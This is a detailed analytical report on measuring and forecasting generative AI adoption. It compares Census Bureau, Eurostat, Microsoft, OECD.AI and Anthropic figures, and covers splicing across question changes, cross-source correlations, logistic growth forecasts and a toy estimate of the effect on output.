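The Census Bureau's employment-weighted adoption rate for firms is 32%, but 41% of workers say they use generative AI for their jobs. If everyone answered accurately, the firm rate could not be lower than the worker rate, because it counts all the workers at an adopting firm. Part of the explanation is that some workers use AI that their employer has not adopted. The Census Bureau asked separately about workers' use of AI in its latest supplement, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment.

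That 41% and the similar figure from the worker survey can both be right only if nearly everyone in those firms uses AI. Otherwise, either some workers overstate their use or some employers don't know about it. Government employees, whom the worker survey includes and the Census survey leaves out, could account for a little of the difference. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major cause of the differences between surveys, because executives report such high adoption. But the executives in his comparison did not answer the Census survey, and its respondents may know less. About 10% to 11% of the Census respondents chose "do not know". Even if all of those firms used AI, the unweighted rate would still be below 30%.

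Many firms have never decided whether they count as using AI. Statistics Finland's longer Finnish release, *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), reports that 55% of enterprises used AI but only 27% had written rules or practices for it. If two accountants use ChatGPT at a firm with no policy, the person filling in the survey has to judge whether the firm uses AI.

A firm's answer may reflect the habits of the person who fills in the survey. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 US employees and found that AI use rises with seniority. An executive who uses a chatbot every day may assume that the firm does too. The executives' survey may encourage this because it asks about personal use first, and Bick and colleagues suspect that this order leads executives to confuse their own use with the firm's.

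German data show how large these effects could be. In the executives' survey, 46% of firms used language models to generate text, while Eurostat found that 9% used AI to generate text, speech or code. Eurostat asks for the manager responsible for IT, who should know at least as much as the executives, so the gap is probably not due to junior staff filling in the form, as happens with some official surveys. Some of it may arise because the executives' figure gives large firms more weight, though in the American data that raised the rate by only nine points.

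### Splicing across a changed question

When a survey changes its question, the figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. For example, an analyst who compared the US rate of about 9.6% for September 2025 with the 18% for December would conclude that AI use had nearly doubled in three months. To get a continuous series, the analyst has to splice it by adjusting the old figures to the new definition.

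The best way to link figures from before and after a change of question is an overlap, in which the statistical office asks a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one. Without an overlap, the analyst has to compare the last old figure with the first new one. The new rate was 1.73 times the old one, or 7.3 percentage points higher, so the analyst can either multiply every earlier figure by 1.73 or add 7.3 points to it.

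| Period | Published rate | Multiplied by 1.73 | With 7.3 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Early 2025 | 7.0% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| October 2025 | 10.0% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The two methods give the same figure at the break but different figures for earlier dates. AI use grew 2.7-fold in about two years if the older figures are adjusted by multiplication, and 1.6-fold if they are adjusted by addition. Addition assumes that 7.3% of firms were already using AI only outside production in September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, which seems too high. Multiplication assumes that use in production and use only outside it always grew at the same rate, but nobody has measured whether they did in the United States.

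A single factor is also wrong for most industries. Allen's figures imply that the rate in manufacturing rose from about 4.7% to 12.2% at the break, but multiplying the old rate by 1.73 gives only 8.1%. An analyst should therefore splice each industry with its own factor and then combine the industries, weighted by number of firms. Size classes also need their own factors, because firms with one to four employees had above-average rates of AI use under the old wording and below-average rates under the new wording.

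Growth rates are safer to calculate within either the old or the new series than across the break between them. Allen calculates that the old measure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. For the level of AI use, analysts should use only the new series, which stood at 19.8% in early May 2026.

Eurostat's series has a less visible break. The EU rate rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, but in 2025 Eurostat added an eighth item to its list of AI technologies, generating pictures, video and sound, which 9.5% of enterprises used. A firm that used only an image generator would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. Outsiders can't tell how many such firms there were, because Eurostat does not publish individual firms' answers. The national offices that collected those answers could show how much of the growth came from the longer list by recalculating the 2025 rate with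 the original seven technologies.

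## Where the sources agree and disagree

The true AI adoption rate is unknown in every country, so nobody can check a traffic panel, telemetry estimate or survey against it. The best available test is convergent validity, meaning agreement between different methods that aim to measure the same thing. This test works well only if the methods have different weaknesses, because sources that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong.

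Two sources can also agree only in part, putting a country in the same broad tier but at different ranks, or at the same rank but with very different percentages.

### What the published correlations show

A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one source that can be predicted from the other using a straight line.

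| Sources compared | *r* | Shared variation | Unshared variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI traffic measure and Eurostat's household survey | 0.63 | 40% | 60% |
| OECD.AI traffic measure and Microsoft's AI User Share | 0.78 | 61% | 39% |
| AI use reported by European workers and by enterprises, in 303 industry-by-country cells | 0.86 | 74% | 26% |

The OECD.AI team calculated the correlations between its traffic measure and the other two sources, and called the measure "strongly aligned" with them. The correlation with Eurostat's figures, 0.63, is weaker than that phrase suggests. If European adoption rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, guessing the European average for every country would typically give an error of about 10 points. Predicting Eurostat's figures from the traffic measure would reduce the typical error only to 7.8 points.

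The two sources disagree partly because they define AI use differently. Eurostat asks people aged 16 to 74 about the last three months and includes apps, while the traffic measure covers all residents, averages single months and counts only websites. The correlation can't separate the effect of these differences from errors in either source.

The samples are also small. The traffic measure covers 37 countries, 17 of them in the EU. Eurostat also publishes figures for a few neighbouring countries, so the 0.63 correlation with Eurostat is probably based on about 20 countries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.84. The comparison with Microsoft would have an interval of 0.61 to 0.88 if it used all 37 countries. The two intervals overlap so much that the traffic measure may agree with Eurostat as well as it does with Microsoft.

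A single country can also raise a correlation. Singapore is far above every other country in the traffic measure and far above the other 36 in Microsoft's table. If the standard deviation is about 10 points in both sources, dropping Singapore would lower the correlation from 0.78 to about 0.7.

Traffic and telemetry may agree partly because they share weaknesses. Both start from visits to chatbot websites, and both can count a person with two devices twice, which inflates the figures most in countries where people own many devices. Neither directly measures the use of chatbot apps on phones. If Indians mostly use chatbots through apps, both measures could rank India too low, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm the ranking.

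Henseke found the 0.86 correlation by comparing the share of workers who said they used AI in 2024 with the share of enterprises that did. Each data point is one industry in one country, such as construction in Denmark, and more precise estimates get more weight. The two surveys had different respondents, so the correlation is good evidence that both detect real differences in AI use.

The correlation between the two surveys is weaker evidence about countries, because much of the variation probably lies between industries. In every country, IT firms use AI far more than construction firms do. If industry accounted for 86% of the variation in both surveys and their industry differences matched perfectly, the correlation would be 0.86 even if their country differences were unrelated.

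### Income as a shared cause

People in rich countries have more computers and more office jobs, so almost any measure of AI use will put rich countries above poor ones. Misra and colleagues found this pattern in Microsoft's measure, and Anthropic found it in the AUI. Two sources could therefore agree mainly because both track income. A partial correlation removes that effect:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

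Here *x* and *y* are the two sources and *z* is income. If the traffic measure and Microsoft's estimate each had a correlation of 0.7 with income, controlling for income would reduce the correlation between them from 0.78 to 0.57.

The public figures allow a small version of this test. The table ranks twelve rich countries by AUI in August 2025, by Microsoft's AI User Share in the second half of 2025, and by GDP per person in 2024 at market exchange rates. The twelve are the AUI's top five and seven other rich countries, so they are not a random sample.

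| Country | AUI | AI User Share | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Singapore | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| South Korea | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| United States | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Canada | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| France | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Japan | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Germany | 12 | 10 | 5 |

For twelve countries, the rank correlation between two columns is 1 − S/286, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each country's two ranks.

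- AUI and AI User Share: the squares add up to 166, so the correlation is 0.42.
- AUI and GDP per person: the squares add up to 208, so the correlation is 0.27.
- AI User Share and GDP per person: the squares add up to 262, so the correlation is 0.08.

These give a partial correlation of 0.41. Controlling for income hardly changes the result, because income does little to separate these twelve countries in either source. But the agreement was weak to begin with, and with so few countries, chance alone can easily produce a rank correlation of 0.42.

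Including poor countries raises the correlation between sources. Nigeria would come last in all three columns, and adding it increases the correlation between the AUI and the AI User Share from 0.42 to 0.54, although the sources agree no better about the other twelve countries. If two sources agreed on which 12 of 24 countries belong in the top half, but their orders within each half were unrelated, their rank correlation would still be about 0.75.

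### Six countries in several sources

| Country | AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | Surveys and website traffic | AI companies' logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4%, 2nd | OECD.AI, January 2026: 63% of residents | AUI 4.57, 2nd |
| France | 47.8%, 5th | Eurostat, 2025: under 46%; Bick and colleagues, early 2026: under 36.3% of workers | AUI 1.94 |
| United States | 31.3%, 21st | Bick and colleagues, early 2026: 43% of workers | AUI 3.62, 6th |
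| Denmark | 31.2%, 22nd | Eurostat, 2025: 48%; Semrush, April 2025: about 50% of internet users | – |
| Japan | 22.5%, 48th | OECD.AI: more than doubled during 2025 | AUI 1.86; OpenAI 35th |
| Tanzania | 6.4%, a regional average from the first half of 2025 | Semrush, April 2025: 4.7% of internet users in all lower-middle-income countries | OpenAI 96th |

The AI User Share covers people aged 15 to 64, Eurostat's rate covers people aged 16 to 74, and the figures from Bick and colleagues cover use at work. The AUI figures date from August 2025, while OpenAI's rankings by messages per person date from the first quarter of 2026. France's rate was below Finland's 46%, the fourth-highest EU rate in Eurostat's data, and below the United Kingdom's 36.3%, the highest European rate in the worker survey.

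The sources broadly agree on which countries have the highest and lowest adoption. Singapore is at or near the top in all of them. Tanzania is near the bottom in both Microsoft's and OpenAI's data, though Microsoft's figure is a regional average. For countries in between, the sources disagree, sometimes by a wide margin.

#### Denmark

Denmark had the highest rate of AI use in the EU in Eurostat's survey, and Semrush's traffic estimates put it among the top five countries for ChatGPT use. But Microsoft ranked it 22nd in the world, behind Hungary and more than 16 points behind France.

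The most likely cause is that Microsoft blends its country estimates towards the global average, which lowers high rates and makes different countries look alike. In its table for the first quarter of 2026, Denmark, Germany, Poland and Italy were all between 30.2% and 31.2%, and each had gained 2.4 or 2.5 points since the previous round. That is growth of nearly 9%, about the same as the growth in the world rate, which is consistent with estimates that consist largely of the global average.

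Eurostat, by contrast, put Denmark 28 points ahead of Italy. Its Italian figure may be too low, but raising it by 12.5 points would still leave a gap of nearly 16. Microsoft would have to publish each country's opt-in rate to settle the matter. The blend explains France's large lead over Denmark only if French users share their data more often than Danes do.

#### The United States and France

Microsoft put France 16.5 points ahead of the United States, while the worker survey put the United States at least 6.7 points ahead of France. The survey covers only people with jobs, but that difference in coverage is too small to reconcile the two results. Bick and colleagues also found that American workers used AI more outside their jobs. Even if workers in the two countries used AI at the same rate, and 70% of working-age people had jobs in both, French people without jobs would have to be 55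 points ahead of their American counterparts to produce Microsoft's gap.

One of the sources must therefore be badly wrong about at least one of the two countries, and it is probably Microsoft's. Its figures rest on a long chain of assumptions, while the survey's American results are close to Pew's. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* still treats the United States' 21st place as real and offers reasons for it.

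Mac owners can't account for the whole gap. If Macs and iPads made up 40% of American computers and tablets, and phones and computers had equal web traffic, Mac and iPad owners would have to be about two and a half times as likely to use AI as Windows users for the American figure to match France's. The AUI also favours the United States, but this is weak support because the index partly reflects Claude's popularity with programmers.

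#### Japan and South Africa

Japan came 35th in OpenAI's ranking and 48th in Microsoft's. Part of the gap may arise because the first version of OpenAI's ranking left out countries with fewer than 5 million people, while small rich countries rank above Japan in Microsoft's. Ranks from lists of different lengths need some adjustment before they can be compared.

Japan rose in both companies' rankings, by eight places in OpenAI's in one quarter and by eight in Microsoft's between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But the website traffic data show much faster growth than Microsoft's estimates do. Japan's traffic measure more than doubled during 2025, while Microsoft's estimate grew by 34% over a similar period. Türkiye's rate also more than doubled in the traffic data, but rose by 30% in Microsoft's.

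Microsoft also placed South Africa 46th, with 23.1% adoption, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. That is two places above Japan, whose GDP per person is about five times as high. South Africans may use AI as much as the Japanese do, but Microsoft infers phone use from general web traffic instead of observing it, and many South Africans go online mainly by phone.

#### India

Adjusting for population can move a country from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom, even within one company's data. In November 2025 India had 5.8% of Claude.ai use, the second-highest share in the world, but ranked 101st of 116 countries when use was adjusted for working-age population. Anthropic published both facts under a heading that called India one of the leading countries in global AI adoption, which is true of its total use but not of its use per working-age person.

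### How little adjacent ranks mean

The United States was 21st in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, in the middle of a tight group.

| Rank | Country | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Austria | 34.1% |
| 19 | Hungary | 32.2% |
| 20 | Taiwan | 31.8% |
| 21 | United States | 31.3% |
| 22 | Denmark | 31.2% |
| 23 | Germany | 31.1% |
| 24 | Poland | 31.0% |
| 25 | Italy | 30.2% |

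The United States would rank 19th if its true figure were two points higher, and 26th or worse if it were two points lower, at 29.3%, because 25 other economies were above 30%. An error of two points is small for this method, because changing a single assumption about phones or overlap can move an estimate by five points or more.

The chance that two countries are in the right order depends on the gap between them and the size of the errors. Suppose each country's figure has an independent random error with the same standard deviation. The error in the difference between two figures then has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large.

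| Order in Microsoft's ranking | Gap in points | Chance the order is right, with errors of 1 point | With errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States above Denmark | 0.1 | 53% | 51% |
| United States above Poland | 0.3 | 58% | 53% |
| United States above Italy | 1.1 | 78% | 60% |
| Austria above United States | 2.8 | 98% | 75% |
| Norway above United States | 17.3 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

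With errors of one point, the claim that Americans use AI more than Danes is only slightly more likely to be true than false. The table leaves out systematic errors. These would not affect the order if they raised or lowered every country's figure together, but many of Microsoft's adjustments differ by country. Systematic errors could therefore put even Norway and the United States in the wrong order.

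Changes in rank call for the same caution. Microsoft wrote that the United States "finally started to move up" when it rose from 24th to 21st. It passed Denmark, Germany and Poland because its rate rose by 3.0 points while each of theirs rose by 2.5, a difference of half a point. Norway fell from third to fifth in the next quarter even though its rate rose, because Ireland and France gained slightly more. South Korea's climb from 16th to 12th is better supported, since its rate rose by 3.5 points, the largest gain of any country, according to InfoQuest (2026), a Thai news agency.

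A company's own figures can also shift a lot between releases. *Claude AI Usage by Country*, by the blogger muratesmer (2026), reports that Israel led the AUI in both August and November 2025, but that its score fell from 7.00 to 4.90. Israel probably had around 10,000 conversations in the August sample, so random sampling would explain a change of only a few per cent. The American index rose slightly over the same months, from 3.62 to 3.69, so a larger denominator can't be the main reason either. Israel's lead over the United States shrank from 93% to 33%.

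Copying errors can reorder countries too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's HAI institute, lists adoption at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, which would put Singapore first. Microsoft's figures for the two countries were 60.9% and 64.0%, so the 54% should probably be 64%.

### Percentages that match by accident

The average adoption rates in the three main sources look close. The OECD.AI team reports 27% for its traffic measure in the last quarter of 2025, 30% for Microsoft's estimates and just under 33% for Eurostat's survey. The team attributes its lower figure to differences in definition, including the six-month window it says Microsoft uses.

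But the 27% is a share of all residents, including children and pensioners. Only about 8% of people aged 65 and over visited a chatbot's website in February 2026. If people aged 15 to 64 are 65% of residents and 90% of chatbot users, the traffic measure implies a working-age rate of about 37%. That is seven points above Microsoft's figure, even though the traffic measure counts only three websites and no apps. The most likely reason is that the traffic measure counts people with two devices twice. The averages also cover different countries, since Eurostat's covers only the EU.

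Singapore's two figures of about 63% also match only by coincidence, because Microsoft's is a share of working-age people and the traffic measure's is a share of everyone. If 70% of Singapore's residents are of working age, Microsoft's users make up only 44% of all residents. Counting users outside that age range would narrow the 19-point gap but is unlikely to close it.

Henseke's worker survey also produced a figure close to Eurostat's. Among employees in the kinds of EU organisations that Eurostat's enterprise survey covers, 13.8% used AI at work in 2024, and Eurostat found that 13.5% of those enterprises used it. Henseke treats the closeness as support for the worker survey, but one figure counts workers and the other counts firms. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the 13.5% of firms might employ 25% of the workers. If 55% of those workers used AI and nobody else did, the worker rate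 would be about 13.8%. If only 30% did, it would be 7.5%, and both surveys could still be accurate.

A source can also put percentages based on different definitions side by side without warning. Stanford HAI says generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, and in the same finding puts the United States at 28.3%. Microsoft's world rate was 16.3% at the time, so the 53% must describe a different population or a broader kind of use. A reader who assumed that 53% and 28.3% measured the same thing would conclude that Americans were far behind the rest of the world.

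## Forecasting how AI will spread

Forecasting AI's spread adds another source of error to those in the adoption rates, because the forecaster has to choose a curve to project past rates into the future.

The usual choice is an S-shaped curve, since many technologies have spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users became few. The most common version is the logistic curve:

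$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

*A(t)* is the adoption rate at time *t*, measured in years. The ceiling *K* is the adoption rate at which the curve levels off. The speed *r* sets how steeply the curve climbs, and the midpoint *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

The logistic curve assumes that people take up a product after meeting others who use it. The yearly gain is *r* × *A* × (1 − *A*/*K*), where *r* is the speed, *A* is current adoption and *K* is the ceiling. With a speed of 0.5 and a ceiling of 60%, a country gains 2.7 percentage points a year when adoption is 6%, 7.5 points when it is 30%, and 2.7 points again when it is 54%.

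### One series and two ceilings

Microsoft's world rate rose from 15.1% in mid-2025 to 18.8% in mid-2026. These two figures can't determine a growth curve's ceiling, speed and midpoint, so the forecaster has to choose the ceiling and calculate the other two from the figures. With a ceiling of 30%, the speed is 0.50 and the midpoint is mid-2025, so growth would already be slowing. With a ceiling of 90%, the speed is 0.27 and the midpoint is mid-2031, so growth would accelerate for another five years.

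| Date | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| End of 2025 | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| Mid-2026 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Mid-2027 | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Mid-2028 | 24.6% | 28.1% |
| Mid-2031 | 28.6% | 45.4% |

The curves differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point between the two known figures, so the data aren't enough to choose between them. Five years later they differ by 17 points, or roughly 900 million working-age people.

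Both curves miss Microsoft's rate for the second half of 2025, 16.3%, by more than half a point. No logistic curve passes through 15.1%, 16.3% and 18.8% at half-year intervals, because the percentage growth of a logistic curve always falls, while here it rose from 8% in the first half-year to 15% in the second. Dating each figure to the middle of its period doesn't remove the problem. Better models may have sped up adoption, summer holidays may have held down the 16.3% figure, or the switch from half-years to quarters may have created the pattern.

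Small errors in the measured adoption rate become larger errors the further ahead the curve goes. If the true rate in mid-2026 was half a percentage point higher or lower than 18.8%, the curve with a 90% ceiling gives between 41% and 50% for mid-2031.

Evidence on the ceiling, the level at which adoption will stop rising, has to come from outside the adoption series. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South, or about 71% worldwide, so adoption could reach 90% only if many more people got online. A ceiling of 30% looks too low, because 26 economies had already passed that rate by early 2026. The true ceiling may well lie between 30% and 90%, but forecasts for 2031 still vary widely across that range.

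The speed can also change. Microsoft links a jump of about five points in South Korea in the second half of 2025 to the release of GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. A curve fitted before that release would have missed the jump. The world rate also combines many national curves with different ceilings and midpoints, so it is not generally logistic.

In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, readers enter their own guess of how widely people will use AI, and the model calculates the consequences.

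### Anthropic's forecast for US states

In January 2026, Anthropic forecast that Claude use per person would become equal across US states in two to five years. It said this would be about ten times as fast as economically important technologies spread in the 20th century.

The forecast uses a state version of the AUI, in which 1 means use in line with a state's working-age population. The District of Columbia led in August 2025 with 3.82, according to Appel and colleagues. Anthropic assumed that every state is heading towards 1:

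$$\ln \text{AUI}_{s,t} = \alpha + \beta \ln \text{AUI}_{s,t-1} + \varepsilon_{s,t}$$

Here *s* is the state, *t* counts quarters, and *ε* is a random error. The constant *α* should be zero if the model is right, and Anthropic's estimates of it were close to zero. The key number is *β*, the share of the gap (in logarithms) that remains after one quarter. If *β* is 0.77, a state with an index of 2 falls to 1.7 after one quarter and 1.5 after two.

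The gap never fully closes in this model, so Anthropic calculated how long it would take to shrink by 90%. At that point, the District of Columbia would still be 14% above the national average.

| Estimate | *β* | Time to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.77 | 2.2 years |
| Ordinary regression, weighted by state size | 0.76 | 2.1 years |
| Two-stage regression | 0.89 | 4.9 years |
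| Two-stage regression, weighted by state size | 0.86 | 3.8 years |
| Anthropic's benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 0.99 | 57 years |

Anthropic ran the two-stage regression because random error can look like convergence. Suppose two states both have a true index of 1.5, but the August sample shows 1.6 for one and 1.4 for the other. In November both will probably measure close to 1.5, so the first will seem to fall and the second to rise. To avoid this, Anthropic replaced each state's August index with the value predicted from its mix of occupations, which sampling error can't affect. The estimates then showed slower convergence and were less precise, and the weighted one was not statistically distinguishable from no convergence.

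#### Three months of data

The forecast is based on only two one-week samples, from August and November 2025, and Anthropic warned that three months of data leave considerable uncertainty. A simpler calculation in the same report shows how much the result depends on the assumed curve. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all states use Claude equally, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. If it kept falling by 0.05 a quarter, it would reach zero in under two years, but if it kept falling by the same proportion each quarter, it would take four years to drop by 90%.

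The two weeks also fell at different times of the school year, with most American students on holiday in early August and in class in mid-November. If coursework makes up more of Claude use in low-use states, their index would rise between August and November every year without any lasting change.

A shift of coding from Claude.ai to Claude Code may also have distorted the estimate, and the two-stage regression can't correct for that. The share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the index between states. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai since August but had risen in the API, where the company's coding agent Claude Code runs. The state index covers only Claude.ai. Suppose one state has 1,000 conversations, half about coding, and an equally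 large state has 500, a fifth about coding. If a fifth of the coding in each state moves to Claude Code, the counts become 900 and 480. The first state's count falls from 2 times the second's to less than 1.9 times, although nobody uses Claude less.

Even the benchmark is only loosely comparable to the spread of AI use. Anthropic based it partly on research by Kalanyi and colleagues. They found that hiring for jobs related to a new technology takes around 50 years to spread across the United States, but people can use a chatbot long before local firms hire anyone to work on one.

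#### The revision

The March report added a third sample, from February 2026. Convergence had continued but slowed, and Anthropic now expected equal use in five to nine years. The new range starts where the old one ended, after only one more quarter of data. In June the company switched from one-week samples to continuous sampling, and the main chapters of its report gave no new estimate. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the index's data page since 26 June.

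Microsoft's first state-level estimates, published in 2026, could provide a separate test once it has released several rounds. Convergence between states in either company's figures would not be enough to predict how far AI will spread nationally, because states could become equal at an adoption rate of 20% or 80%.

### No convergence between countries

Anthropic found no such convergence between countries. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

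The contrast with US states is plausible because states share a language, prices and a payment system, and their incomes differ far less than those of countries. It is reasonable to assume that Utah and Virginia will end up with similar rates of use, but much less reasonable to assume this of Nigeria and Singapore.

The small rise in concentration is harder to interpret, because a sample from a different month might have shown no change. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Since coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the poorest countries, the drop would have lowered their index more than that of rich countries.

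### Late adoption and low ceilings

Historical research distinguishes two ways a country can fall behind. It can start using a technology later than others, or start at the same time but never use it as much.

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, compared these delays with penetration, which is how much of a technology a country uses in the long run. Over two centuries, the delays in poor countries moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in penetration grew. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these two changes account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries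 since 1820.

The distinction matters for AI because both kinds of lag look alike at first. In the table, all three countries have a speed of 0.5. The leader has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint in 2029. The late adopter follows the same curve four years later. The low-ceiling country starts at the same time as the leader but levels off at 40%.

| Year | Leader | Late adopter | Low-ceiling country |
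|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15% | 2% | 7% |
| 2031 | 58% | 22% | 29% |
| 2041 | 80% | 79% | 40% |

The late adopter and the low-ceiling country both fall further behind the leader between 2026 and 2031, but only the late adopter later catches up. Microsoft's finding that the gap between the Global North and South is widening in percentage points is therefore consistent with the South either catching up later or never catching up.

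The ratio between the northern and southern rates doesn't show whether the South is simply later, either. If it were, and both groups were on the same curve with a 90% ceiling, the ratio would fall by only about 3% a year. Errors in Microsoft's method could easily hide a change that small.

History suggests that lagging penetration is a bigger concern than late arrival. ChatGPT reached most countries within a year or two of its release, a far shorter delay than 45 years. But Comin and Mestieri's definition of penetration includes how much each person uses a technology, which adoption rates don't measure. They also had decades of data for most of their technologies, while every country series on generative AI covers less than four years.

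### The comparison with the PC and the internet

Another way to forecast AI's spread is to assume it will spread like an earlier technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison, using American surveys. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Personal computers reached 20% three years after the IBM PC's release. The internet reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and 60% after seven.

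The comparison between computer use in 1984 and generative AI use in 2024 is unusually fair in one respect, because the two surveys asked workers nearly the same question. In October 1984 the Census Bureau's labour force survey asked, "Do you [directly] use a computer for your job?" Forty years later, Bick and colleagues asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Neither question sets a minimum amount of use or a time limit, so a "yes" means roughly the same thing in both years. Bick and colleagues also copied the older survey's questions about employment and weighted their sample to match its population.

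The two surveys differed in most other ways. The 1984 survey used a probability sample, while the 2024 one used an online panel. The AI question came with a definition and examples, and only the 74.5% of people who had heard of generative AI had to answer it. The 1984 question covered any computer, so it would have included office workers at mainframe terminals, which firms had used since long before the IBM PC. The older survey measured use outside work by asking only about computers at home, while the AI question covered use anywhere, including on a phone. This difference probably exaggerates the gap between 34% for AI and 5% for computers.

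#### Start dates

The measured speed at which each technology spread depends on the starting year. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 for computers, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI, partly based on answers from ChatGPT. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, had already gone on sale in 1977. Counted from that year, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, rather than three.

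The original paper concluded that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, because it compared the 27% of workers using AI after two years with the 25% using PCs after three. In late 2025, three years after AI's launch, the same survey found that 41% of workers used it. Measured from the researchers' own start dates, AI was therefore well ahead of the PC at work too.

#### Price and existing infrastructure

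Buying a computer in 1984 was a major expense, and getting online in the 1990s required a computer, a modem and a subscription. A chatbot costs nothing to try, and by 2022 nearly 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access. Generative AI could spread quickly in part because computers and the internet were already widespread.

The comparison with computers is weaker as a forecast because someone who had paid for a computer had a strong reason to keep using it, while someone who tries a free chatbot can drop it without losing anything. In the 2024 survey, 7.3% of adults said they used generative AI but had not done so in the previous week. The 1984 computer survey didn't ask how often people used one, so there is no equivalent figure for computers. Bick and colleagues also caution that equal adoption at work need not mean equal benefits, since workers will adopt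 a cheap tool for a smaller gain.

The forecast depends heavily on which earlier technology is used as the precedent. If American use of AI keeps rising from 39.6% towards a ceiling of 100% at the PC's average speed between its third and 22nd years, it reaches 54% in late 2029. If it follows the internet between its second and seventh years, it reaches 80% by then.

### Changes of method that look like diffusion

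A forecaster can mistake a change in how a source counts users for new adoption. ChatGPT's traffic was briefly counted twice when its web address changed, a surge in VPN use can add foreign users to a small country's count, and a survey's results can jump when its question changes. A forecaster who fits a curve across such a jump will overestimate the growth rate, and the forecast's error will grow every year.

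In the US business survey, for example, the share of firms using AI was 3.7% in September 2023 and 18% in December 2025, but the Census Bureau broadened the question between those dates. A logistic curve through the two figures, with a ceiling of 90%, predicts that 49% of American firms will use AI by December 2027. The broader question gave 18% in December 2025 and 19.8% in early May 2026, and the same kind of curve through those figures predicts 28%. This second forecast is based on only five months of data, but both of its figures come from the same question.

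Consistency matters more than accuracy for some purposes. If a source always counts 20% too many users, a curve fitted to its data will have a ceiling 20% too high, but the speed and midpoint will be right. If the overcount grows from 10% to 20% over the period, all three can be wrong.

Repeated measurement with a constant method could also show which of the two ceilings better fits Microsoft's world series. Suppose each mid-year figure has a random error of about 0.3 points. The two curves are only 1.1 points apart in mid-2027, which is too close to tell them apart given the errors in the earlier figures. By mid-2028 they are 3.4 points apart, about three times the likely combined error, so a single new figure would probably rule one out.

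For this to work, Microsoft would have to keep its list of tools and its reference period fixed, or publish a fixed series alongside an updated one. It already charts a three-month average for the world and Japan going back to December 2024, so it probably has the records to publish the same series for every country. From 2027, Anthropic's continuous sampling could also allow comparisons of the same month in different years, which would remove the effect of school holidays.

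Surveys could also track how many people start and stop using AI by questioning the same people each year. Suppose adoption rises from 30% to 35%. It may be that 5% of people started using AI and nobody stopped, or that 15% started and 10% stopped. The second case suggests that adoption will level off at a lower rate, unless people who stopped come back, but surveys that question different people each year would show the same five-point rise in both cases.

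## From usage figures to economic impact

Even a correct forecast of how many people will use AI would not show how much more a country will produce. The increase also depends on how long people use it, how much of that time is for work, how much time it saves, what they do with the saved time, and how much the work matters to the economy.

### From users to output

In the invented country, 200 of the 1,000 working-age people used a chatbot in the last month. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 have jobs and work 150 hours a month each, or 105,000 hours in total.

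| Step | Assumption | Result | Where country figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20% of working-age people | 200 users | Rankings, surveys and traffic estimates |
| Hours of use | 10 hours a month each | 2,000 hours | Worker surveys in a few countries, traffic estimates |
| Use for work | 40% of the hours | 800 hours | Company logs; Eurostat counts people, not hours |
| Time saved | Half an hour per hour of use | 400 hours | Workers' own estimates in a few countries |
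| Use of the saved time | Half goes into extra work | 200 hours | Danish survey |
| Weight in the economy | An hour of this work produces 1.5 times the average | Equal to 300 average hours | Wages by occupation |

The extra work equals 300 hours out of 105,000, or about 0.3% of output. If each user spent 20 hours a month with AI instead of 10, the gain would double while the adoption rate stayed at 20%.

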